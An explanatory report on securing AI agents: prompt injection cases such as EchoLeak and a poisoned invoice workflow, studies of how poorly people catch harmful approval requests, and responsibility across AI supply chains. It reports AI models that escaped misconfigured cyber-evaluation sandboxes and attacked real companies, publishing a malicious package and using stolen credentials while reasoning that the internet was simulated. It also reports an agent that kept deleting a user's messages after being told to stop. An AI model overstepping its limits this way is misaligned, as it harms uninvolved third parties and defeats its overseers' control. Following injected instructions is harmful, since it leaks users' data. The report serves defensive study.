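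They also argue that research has to come before attacks to prevent them. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry for *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Kathrin Grosse, who led the practitioner survey, was one of the two main authors. The group accepts that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks, although the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. They still recommend preparing for rarer attacks, because these could do great damage and an agent's freedom to act could make it worse. EchoLeak supports their case, because researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before anyone is known to have used it.

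*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) defends the use of a gradient attack as a stand-in for an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the ones that work. On that assumption, the two attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next change, and the gradient finds good ones faster. A detector that withstands the gradient attack should then withstand the random one, given the same permitted changes and a similar number of attempts. This reasoning is reasonable for small alterations to a file, but it would not have helped much with the phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' study, most of which were unlike anything the detector had encountered before.

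One weakness of the argument from preparation is that it could justify work on any attack. Research is fairly cheap, and a few teams can study an attack that may never come. But deploying a defence costs every organisation that adopts it, and the money may come out of checking software suppliers or protecting passwords. An organisation choosing defences today has good reason to start with the attacks in the incident reports. If it uses an agent that reads strangers' messages and can reach private files, it should also plan for carefully crafted prompt injection, since an attacker needs so little to try it.

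### Who holds the missing data?

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know how often attackers try each method against working systems and how often they succeed. The companies that run AI services have the closest data in their logs, which include attempts that their filters blocked. Researchers cannot tell from successes alone whether an attack is rare or is common but usually stopped, so it is unclear which of these explains prompt injection's 12th place.

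Incident response firms, such as Mandiant, know how attackers got in. If their files showed that stolen credentials and tampered packages caused nearly all losses, even where investigators had full records of what the AI system did, the critics would have a strong argument. If the files contained many injections that never became public, the argument for preparation would be stronger. Governments also hold evidence about national security threats. It is largely classified, and Gekker and colleagues want governments to share more of it with AI companies.

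Investigating a harmful action by an AI agent requires the sequence of messages, tool calls and memory changes that led to it, but the organisation running the agent may not have kept this record. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months where its logging rules apply, but does not specify fields for tool calls or memory. An attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually could go unnoticed for more than six months, by which time the earliest logs may have been deleted.

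Google repeated its search on several monthly copies of the web, and anyone can do the same with the public archive. Searching each copy for attacks that researchers have already published would show how long criminals take to adopt them. Organisations would have time to wait for incidents before paying for defences if that delay were several years, but not if it were a few months.

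## Can people supervise an AI agent well enough to stop an attack?

Filters miss some prompt injections, so many products rely on a person as the last check. Before an AI agent sends a file or runs a command, it asks the user for approval. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people stop between about one in seven and about three in four harmful actions this way. The share depends on how much the request explains, and probably on how often people see a harmful one. Most people do not notice an attack when no request prompts them to look.

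### From the request to the refusal

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. To prevent the leak, the agent has to pause, and the user has to read the request, understand what it would do, judge that it breaks the original instruction, and refuse.

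An agent may never pause for a person's approval. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's browser loaded an image, a step that nobody had to approve. A pause is also unreliable if it depends on the agent following instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recalls a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

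Users also switch off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, started in a mode that skips them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports about agents working on files. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

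Users who do get a request may not read it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review, when they were tired or short of time.

Reading a request does not help much if it leaves out what matters. Many requests show a command but not its effect. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. In the invoice example, the user can read every word of the request and find nothing wrong, because the agent put the raw data into the file several steps earlier.

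Judging an agent's actions is hard because an unwanted action can look helpful. In Yan's study, an agent managing a trip asked to phone the airport to confirm the flight, although the task didn't include a call. Of the 34 people who approved or refused every action themselves, 30 approved the call. That may have been sensible, but an attacker can also choose an action that looks helpful.

Finally, a refusal interrupts work that the user wants done. Before Yan's simulation began, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. The agent later asked one group 56 times for permission to do something they had ruled out, and they approved 24 of these requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar weakness when 48 people supervised a web agent in four ways. The supervision method affected how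 often the agent did something problematic more reliably than it affected whether people corrected the problem once they could see it.

### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the decline in attention that follows repeated exposure to similar warnings or requests. The classic evidence comes from older software. Hossain and colleagues cite Adrienne Porter Felt's 2012 study of Android phones, in which few users paid attention to the permission screens or understood them. They also cite a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, which found that people tended to automatically accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But habituation is not inevitable. A 2013 study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that the warnings' effect depended strongly on their design.

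Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for other evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later research found that people monitor a system less closely when it is reliable. Fewer requests might reduce habituation but would do little for someone who simply trusts the agent.

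Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, but a user can reject a plan because they want a different approach, without having spotted a danger. Engineers using another coding tool, HULA, approved 82% of its plans, according to *Waypoint* (2026).

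Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its approval rates. The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

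That drop looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random, and people who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Even early in the session, more than four in five people approved the dangerous command, so fatigue during the session cannot be the main explanation. They may have brought the habit from other software, trusted the agent, or failed to recognise the danger. The code was also not their own, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in a low score, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automated check.

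### Do people notice that someone has manipulated the agent?

An approval request at least tells the user that there is a decision to make. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what people notice while they are getting on with a task. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour a particular candidate. In another, a malicious email made it send out private information and delete the evidence.

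With only a general warning at the start, participants reported or suspected something unusual 8.6% of the time and described the attack correctly 2.7% of the time. A reminder beside every answer raised the first figure to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. The alert helped most where checking was easy. Detection rose from 6% to 40% when the agent had written a poor cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% when it had inflated the price of one travel option.

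The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. They also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. That is higher than the rate for any group, so the group rates are presumably percentages of tasks, not people. Even so, most attacks went unnoticed under every kind of warning.

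Dissanayake and colleagues studied accidental errors instead of attacks. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but contained a defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5. They took nearly twice as long over the tasks in which they found the defect.

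A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The two studies found different effects of expertise. In one, programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and beginners fixed 17%. In the other, by Li and colleagues, IT professionals did no better than other people. Perhaps people need programming skill to find a bug, but won't suspect an agent unless something gives them a reason to. Li and colleagues argue that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but a gap of 6.8% to 9.6% is too small to support that.

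The table compares these results with those of Yan and of Hossain and colleagues, who both asked people to approve or refuse an agent's actions. For each study, it shows results from the group with the simplest form of supervision.

| Study | People in the study | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 | An attack on the agent, after one general warning | 8.6% |
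| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Defects in code that had passed its checks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 | Harmful actions, which made up half of all requests | 45% |
| Yan | 113 | Actions outside the task, which made up 7 of 18 requests | 60% |

"Caught" means noticed in the first study, fixed in the third and refused in the others, so the order is only a rough guide. People did best in the two studies where harmful requests were most common. Yan's requests also described each action in everyday language, such as reading recent bank transactions, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. The studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the frequency of harmful requests or their wording mattered more.

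### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are much rarer at work than in these experiments. Suppose an organisation's agents read 100,000 messages, and 20 of them contain an attack. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, and a person reviews everything it flags.

real attacks flagged = 20 × 0.95 = 19

harmless messages flagged = 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

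The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. The detector classifies about 99% of messages correctly, yet more than 98% of its alerts are false because harmless messages far outnumber attacks. Catching every attack would barely help, since only 20 of 1,020 alerts would then be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, leaving 19 real attacks among about 119 alerts.

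Actual error rates can be lower than in the example. In Anthropic's test of an early version of its automated check, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the test included only 52 dangerous examples. At those rates, with the same 20 attacks, about 4% of alerts would be for real attacks.

A reviewer who dismissed all 1,019 alerts unread would be right 98% of the time, but would let through every attack the detector had caught. Daily experience would therefore lead the reviewer to believe that alerts do not matter. An attacker could deliberately make this worse by flooding the reviewer with requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that a system has to limit how often it sends the reviewer requests, partly to prevent such flooding.

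### What phishing training achieved at a hospital

Organisations often respond to careless clicking with training, and phishing offers the best evidence on whether that works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, then sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month, using ten different messages. Employees who clicked on the link saw a training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. The training was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

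Training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since some messages fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken their yearly security course and how often they clicked.

In a typical month, only about 10% of employees clicked on a phishing email and so saw a training page. More than half of them left the page within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter finished the training. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The result is in line with an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which trained employees did slightly worse than untrained ones.

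Training about AI agents would probably have the same delivery problem, because people who are trying to finish something else have the same reason to close a lesson that interrupts them. The content of phishing training may not carry over, however. The recipient of a phishing email can see evidence of the attack, such as an odd sender or link, but the user may never see the attacker's text in a prompt injection. A course on spotting suspicious wording would not have helped the employee in EchoLeak.

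But training can cover more than detection, such as which accounts staff should not connect to an agent or what they should report. The hospital experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show whether training helps with either.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic about practice with simulated attacks. Among participants who noticed an attack after one of the stronger warnings, more than 90% said they would be more careful in future. The history of phishing training is a reason to discount such statements. Laboratory studies and quizzes mostly showed that it worked, while large field experiments with a control group found little or no benefit. Dissanayake and colleagues measured behaviour instead. After they showed participants their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But every participant received this feedback, so practice alone may explain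 the rise.

### The case that oversight gives false assurance

Many policies require a person to oversee automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act does so for high-risk systems. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also lead an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, and the agency and the supplier can then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green recommends that institutions justify using the algorithm in the first place and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

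Green was writing about government decisions, not attackers or AI agents. An attacker makes the argument stronger, because they can choose the action a reviewer is least likely to question rather than wait for the reviewer to miss something by chance.

Several of the newer studies also found that people feel safer than they are. Yan's participants felt equally in control under three systems, although one of them blocked far fewer unwanted actions than the system in which people decided everything themselves. In Li and colleagues' study, people who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

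Approval requests may still be useful if they add little burden, since even Anthropic's testers stopped one dangerous command in seven. But Green's argument does show that an organisation cannot count a request as protection without measuring how people respond to it. There is also little agreement on what adequate supervision means. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, has asked NIST to set expectations for "human-in-the-loop" practices.

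### Would rarer and clearer requests work?

Defenders of human oversight reply that the failures come from poorly designed requests for approval. They argue that people can supervise an agent if requests are rare, clear and important. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a version of this, in which the system logs low-risk steps for later review and asks for explicit approval only before high-impact actions.

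Yan's study is a fair test of asking people to approve fewer actions. It compared three systems over the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People in the first group decided on every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven unwanted ones. People in the third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then answered 10.9 requests on average.

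Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. People who saw all 18 requests approved 40% of the unwanted actions. Those who saw only the ten that the model forwarded to them approved 46%, although most of those requests were for something unwanted. People who had written their own rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, but that figure is hard to interpret because their rules had already blocked or allowed some actions. Ten requests in a few minutes is still frequent by most standards, but if asking less often were enough, the second group should have done better than the first.

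The evidence for making approval requests clearer is stronger. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of an approval request, 20 people to each version. The first briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the same facts as the third into a statement of what would happen. In the invoice example, the user would read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor.

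| Version of the request | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Organising it better may also have helped, but with so few participants, the difference between the last two versions could be chance. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants let through 7 of 30 harmful actions with both versions, and a careful attacker would presumably aim for such cases.

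A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned how a Microsoft web agent shows users a record of its work. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but barely changed their overall accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new design.

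Evidence is mixed on whether people supervise an agent more closely when the stakes are high. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent on sites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked. They mostly let the agent carry on, but nearly always checked its actions when it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. In Li and colleagues' study, participants rated a medical report as the most serious of the nine tasks, but those given the general warning noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. No confirmation request interrupted them during that task, so people may need a prompt telling them when to check, even if they know the task is important.

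None of these experiments tested rare, clear and consequential requests with attacks as infrequent as real ones. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and the researchers expect habituation to become the main risk when few requests are harmful. Their best version also takes time to read. Anthropic says its users could face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep reading them carefully for long if they approved almost every one.

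## Who is responsible for AI security inside and between organisations?

A person who approves an agent's request is usually the last of several people who could have stopped an attack. Others chose the training data, trained the model, built the application and decided which files it could open. They often work for different organisations, and each sees only part of the risk. Whoever notices a problem may be unable to fix it, and someone else may bear the loss.

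### One product and its supply chain

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to process car claims. A developer trained the language model partly on text from a car repair forum. A software company, the application builder, rents the model and built the assistant, which reads claimants' emails, looks up their policies and prepares payments. The insurer's IT department, the system operator, connects the assistant to the mailbox and the payment system. A claims handler approves each payment.

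The forum is the first place where something can go wrong. If someone fills it with posts meant to poison a model, the moderators may delete them, but they can't remove the posts from a copy the developer has already downloaded. The developer could filter out the posts or retrain the model, but it collects text from many sites and may never look closely at this one.

The developer knows from its own tests that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an email. It can make this rarer but cannot rule it out, and it may not know that anyone has connected the model to a payment system. The builder knows about the connection and can limit the damage, for example by letting the assistant pay only into accounts that the insurer has already verified.

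The insurer's IT department can see that the assistant has access to every policy file, and can narrow that access if the builder's product allows it. But it cannot inspect the model, and may not be told when the builder switches to a new version. The usual security questionnaires for suppliers are little help because, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), they leave out questions specific to AI, such as how a supplier manages versions of open-source models and what it does when a model produces harmful output.

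The claims handler may be the first to see a strange payment, and she can refuse it but can't fix the cause. If she complains that the assistant has become inconsistent, the supplier's ordinary support staff may not recognise that this could be a security incident, as the Coalition for Secure AI warns.

| Problem | Who is likely to see it first | Who can fix the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned posts in the training data | Forum moderators, if anyone | Developer |
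| Model obeys instructions in an email | Developer in tests, claims handler in use | Nobody fully; the builder can limit the damage |
| Assistant can open too many files | Insurer's IT department | Insurer's IT department, if the product allows it |
| New model version behaves differently | Claims handler | Developer or builder |
| Approval requests leave out what matters | Claims handler | Builder |

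Only in the third row can the party that sees the problem also fix it, and even then it depends on the builder.

Responsibility can also be unclear within the insurer. The head of claims wanted the assistant, the IT department connected it, and the compliance team approved the supplier. Each could reasonably assume that another had checked the payment function. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reported in July 2025 that many organisations struggled to say who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision. It recommends that security chiefs and the people leading AI projects work together from the start, since neither group knows enough alone.

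### What practitioners thought their job was

Researchers had found similar confusion in companies that built their own models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed machine learning developers and security staff at companies and public bodies. Most of the organisations lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems or respond to attacks on them. Security staff tended to assume that popular machine learning libraries were already hardened against attack, and organisations that bought machine learning as a service left its security to the provider.

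Bieringer and colleagues, in *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), asked developers to describe their systems and where an attacker might strike. The developers often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. But they thought about whole workflows, while most academic research looked at single models. The developers' view was better in this respect, because real attackers often go through the software around a model.

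Mink and colleagues interviewed data scientists and data engineers to find out why companies did not deploy known defences. The paper's title, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), quotes one participant. Practitioners lacked security knowledge, but they also could not judge how much risk they faced, and their employers rewarded other goals. Training would therefore do little for a data scientist whose manager cares only about accuracy and deadlines.

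These were small interview studies, which are good at uncovering reasons but cannot show how common each reason is. They also predate the wide use of AI agents. Many organisations now buy an assistant instead of training a model, so a purchasing or IT department with no data scientists may make the decision that matters for security.

### Do organisations check AI tools before using them?

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. This includes the 40% of all organisations surveyed that review their tools periodically and the 24% that assess them once. Roughly a third had no process.

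The Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services. It surveyed people between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept the answers of 804 qualified respondents. They included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, according to IT-Online. Many respondents were therefore describing work they were responsible for.

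The rise from 37% to 64% is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may overstate the change. The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents. The figures compare two groups of respondents rather than tracking the same organisations, and the second group may have been better prepared from the start.

Organisations that answer "yes" may also have done checks of very different quality. One may have simulated attacks on the tool, while another asked the supplier to fill in a form. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed the organisational causes of past disasters and applied them to AI. They warn that people can come to treat risk management as an end in itself, without reducing the risk. Insurers, auditors and customers may ask whether a process exists, which encourages organisations to create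 one whether or not it works.

### Tools that nobody approved

An organisation cannot check a tool it does not know its staff are using. Security specialists call such use "shadow AI". In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted the company's source code into ChatGPT to get help with debugging. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that the engineers exposed code in several sessions without realising it.

In the insurance example, a claims handler who finds the official assistant slow might paste a claimant's medical letter into a free chatbot. Neither the application builder nor the IT department was involved in that decision, and the controls they built into the assistant do not apply to the chatbot. Banning chatbots may encourage staff to hide their use, much as strict password rules led people to write their passwords down. Providing an approved tool that meets their needs would probably work better,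 though some staff would still prefer their own.

It is hard to measure how common this is because employees have a reason not to tell their employer, and security chiefs can report only the cases they have found. The chiefs' worry is easier to measure. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 34% named data leaks through generative AI as their leading concern about the technology for 2026, up from 22% the year before. These figures cover leaks through both approved and unapproved tools.

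Organisations also have to decide what approved agents may open. Most access management systems assume human users with fairly predictable habits, but an agent may work continuously across several systems and make decisions on its own. The World Economic Forum warns that without strong governance, agents can accumulate excessive privileges. When an employee changes departments, her manager usually asks IT to change her access, but nobody may remember to reduce the broad access an agent received for a trial.

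### Who pays for a control, and who benefits?

Even a company that knows about a risk may have little financial reason to reduce it. Suppose the claims assistant causes expected losses of €500,000 a year. The application builder bears €50,000 of this through lost business, the insurer bears €150,000, and claimants bear €300,000. The builder could add a check that costs €100,000 a year and prevents 80% of the losses.

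total losses prevented = 0.8 × €500,000 = €400,000

losses prevented for the builder = 0.8 × €50,000 = €40,000

The check is worth four times its cost, but the builder would lose €60,000 a year by adding it. Economists call the harm to the others an externality, because it does not appear in the accounts of the company making the decision.

The insurer could solve the problem by paying the full €100,000 for the check, which would save it €120,000. But it would have to know that the risk exists and be able to tell whether the check works. If it can't tell a good check from a poor one, it has no reason to pay more for the good one, and a builder that does a poor one can charge less. If the insurer bore only €100,000 of the losses instead of €150,000, it would save just €80,000 and would not pay either, although the check would still be well worth having.

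Gekker and colleagues argue that the companies developing the most advanced models face attacks by foreign governments, and that some of the defences cost more than any one company can justify commercially. They therefore propose public investment.

Kroll and colleagues describe how such incentives affected Boeing. Under business pressure, the company suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. It told regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military aircraft. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Two fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues also object that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and consumers, who have little influence over how the system works.

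Companies pay for security when they expect to bear the loss themselves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a programme that began in April 2026, when the company judged that its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Among other measures, it cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. By the company's own account, the programme did not cover tests of its models, especially those run by outside companies. That fits the economic argument, because a security failure in those tests would mostly hurt people outside Anthropic, but the company may simply have overlooked them.

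### The tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computer systems. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The testing company Irregular built some of these exercises for Anthropic and other developers. The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made the internet available.

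Anthropic found real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, and on 30 July it reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

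| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
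| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application |

The package was available for less than an hour on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The organisational failure

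Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company verified that the environment was sealed or monitored the tests closely enough to notice that it wasn't. Anthropic admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

The instructions were also poor. They wrongly said there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the secret. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the environment is misconfigured. Partners should also check the network before every test, make sure the exercise can be solved, and monitor each run so they can stop it.

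Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional company name matches a real one, but missed a little-known domain. Customers typically wanted results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring was hard because a log of a hacking exercise is full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong.

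Anthropic's first count gives a similar rate, six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But a rare failure becomes likely when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. Irregular's difficulty with its logs doesn't explain why nobody checked the internet connection beforehand. Checking it would have been far easier than finding an attack afterwards.

Irregular also says that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, from a single scenario. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and describes all three. Anthropic's account is more convincing, because a coincidence of names cannot explain the PyPI attack. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He also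 pointed out that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular had earlier declined to tell journalists whether other clients had the same problem, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

Other Irregular clients had incidents during its tests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in an Irregular test for its model's attack on a real website. Meta gave a similar explanation, and Willison reports that Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into systems in May, also during an Irregular test. Four competing developers had relied on the same supplier. Sharing a specialist saves each of them money, but one weak process can then affect them all. The incidents are a good argument for the red-teaming specifications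 that Gekker and colleagues recommend, even though Irregular helped write the recommendation.

Other testers may have avoided the problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had attacked third parties in its own tests.

The companies that the models attacked were in the weakest position. They had no contract with Irregular or the developers, had not agreed to take part, and could not have known that a test was under way. More checking would have taken Irregular and its customers a few hours, but the benefit would have gone to companies they had never heard of.

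### The models' conduct

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). It based this view on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic revised its view in September, after its researchers re-ran the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task.

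Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in its reasoning, but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

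The internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign that newer models behave better, but in later experiments the model continued the attack in most re-runs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, not as four independent model failures. That correctly explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic itself believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But it doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. In a separate test, Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers, and no misconfiguration caused this because the UK's AI Security Institute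 had given the model internet access on purpose.

Sealing the environment would have protected the companies in these cases, but it would not have changed how the model behaves elsewhere. Better training could make attacks less likely without ruling them out. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulation may have looked artificial to the models, so these rates are only a rough guide to real situations.

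The models' conduct also stems partly from a decision by Anthropic. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries and one without. In some of these exercises, the model could not legitimately complete the task and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake, and their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

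## How can technical and human measures be combined in one system?

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, compares each invoice with the purchase order, and prepares a payment for a clerk to approve. An attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The company could train the model to ignore such instructions, screen the mail with a filter, or rely on the clerk. Each of these defences works only if the model, filter or clerk detects the attack. The company could also limit what the agent can do, so that a successful attack causes little damage.

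### Why the model cannot be the only defence

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), reports that most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported failure rates near zero.

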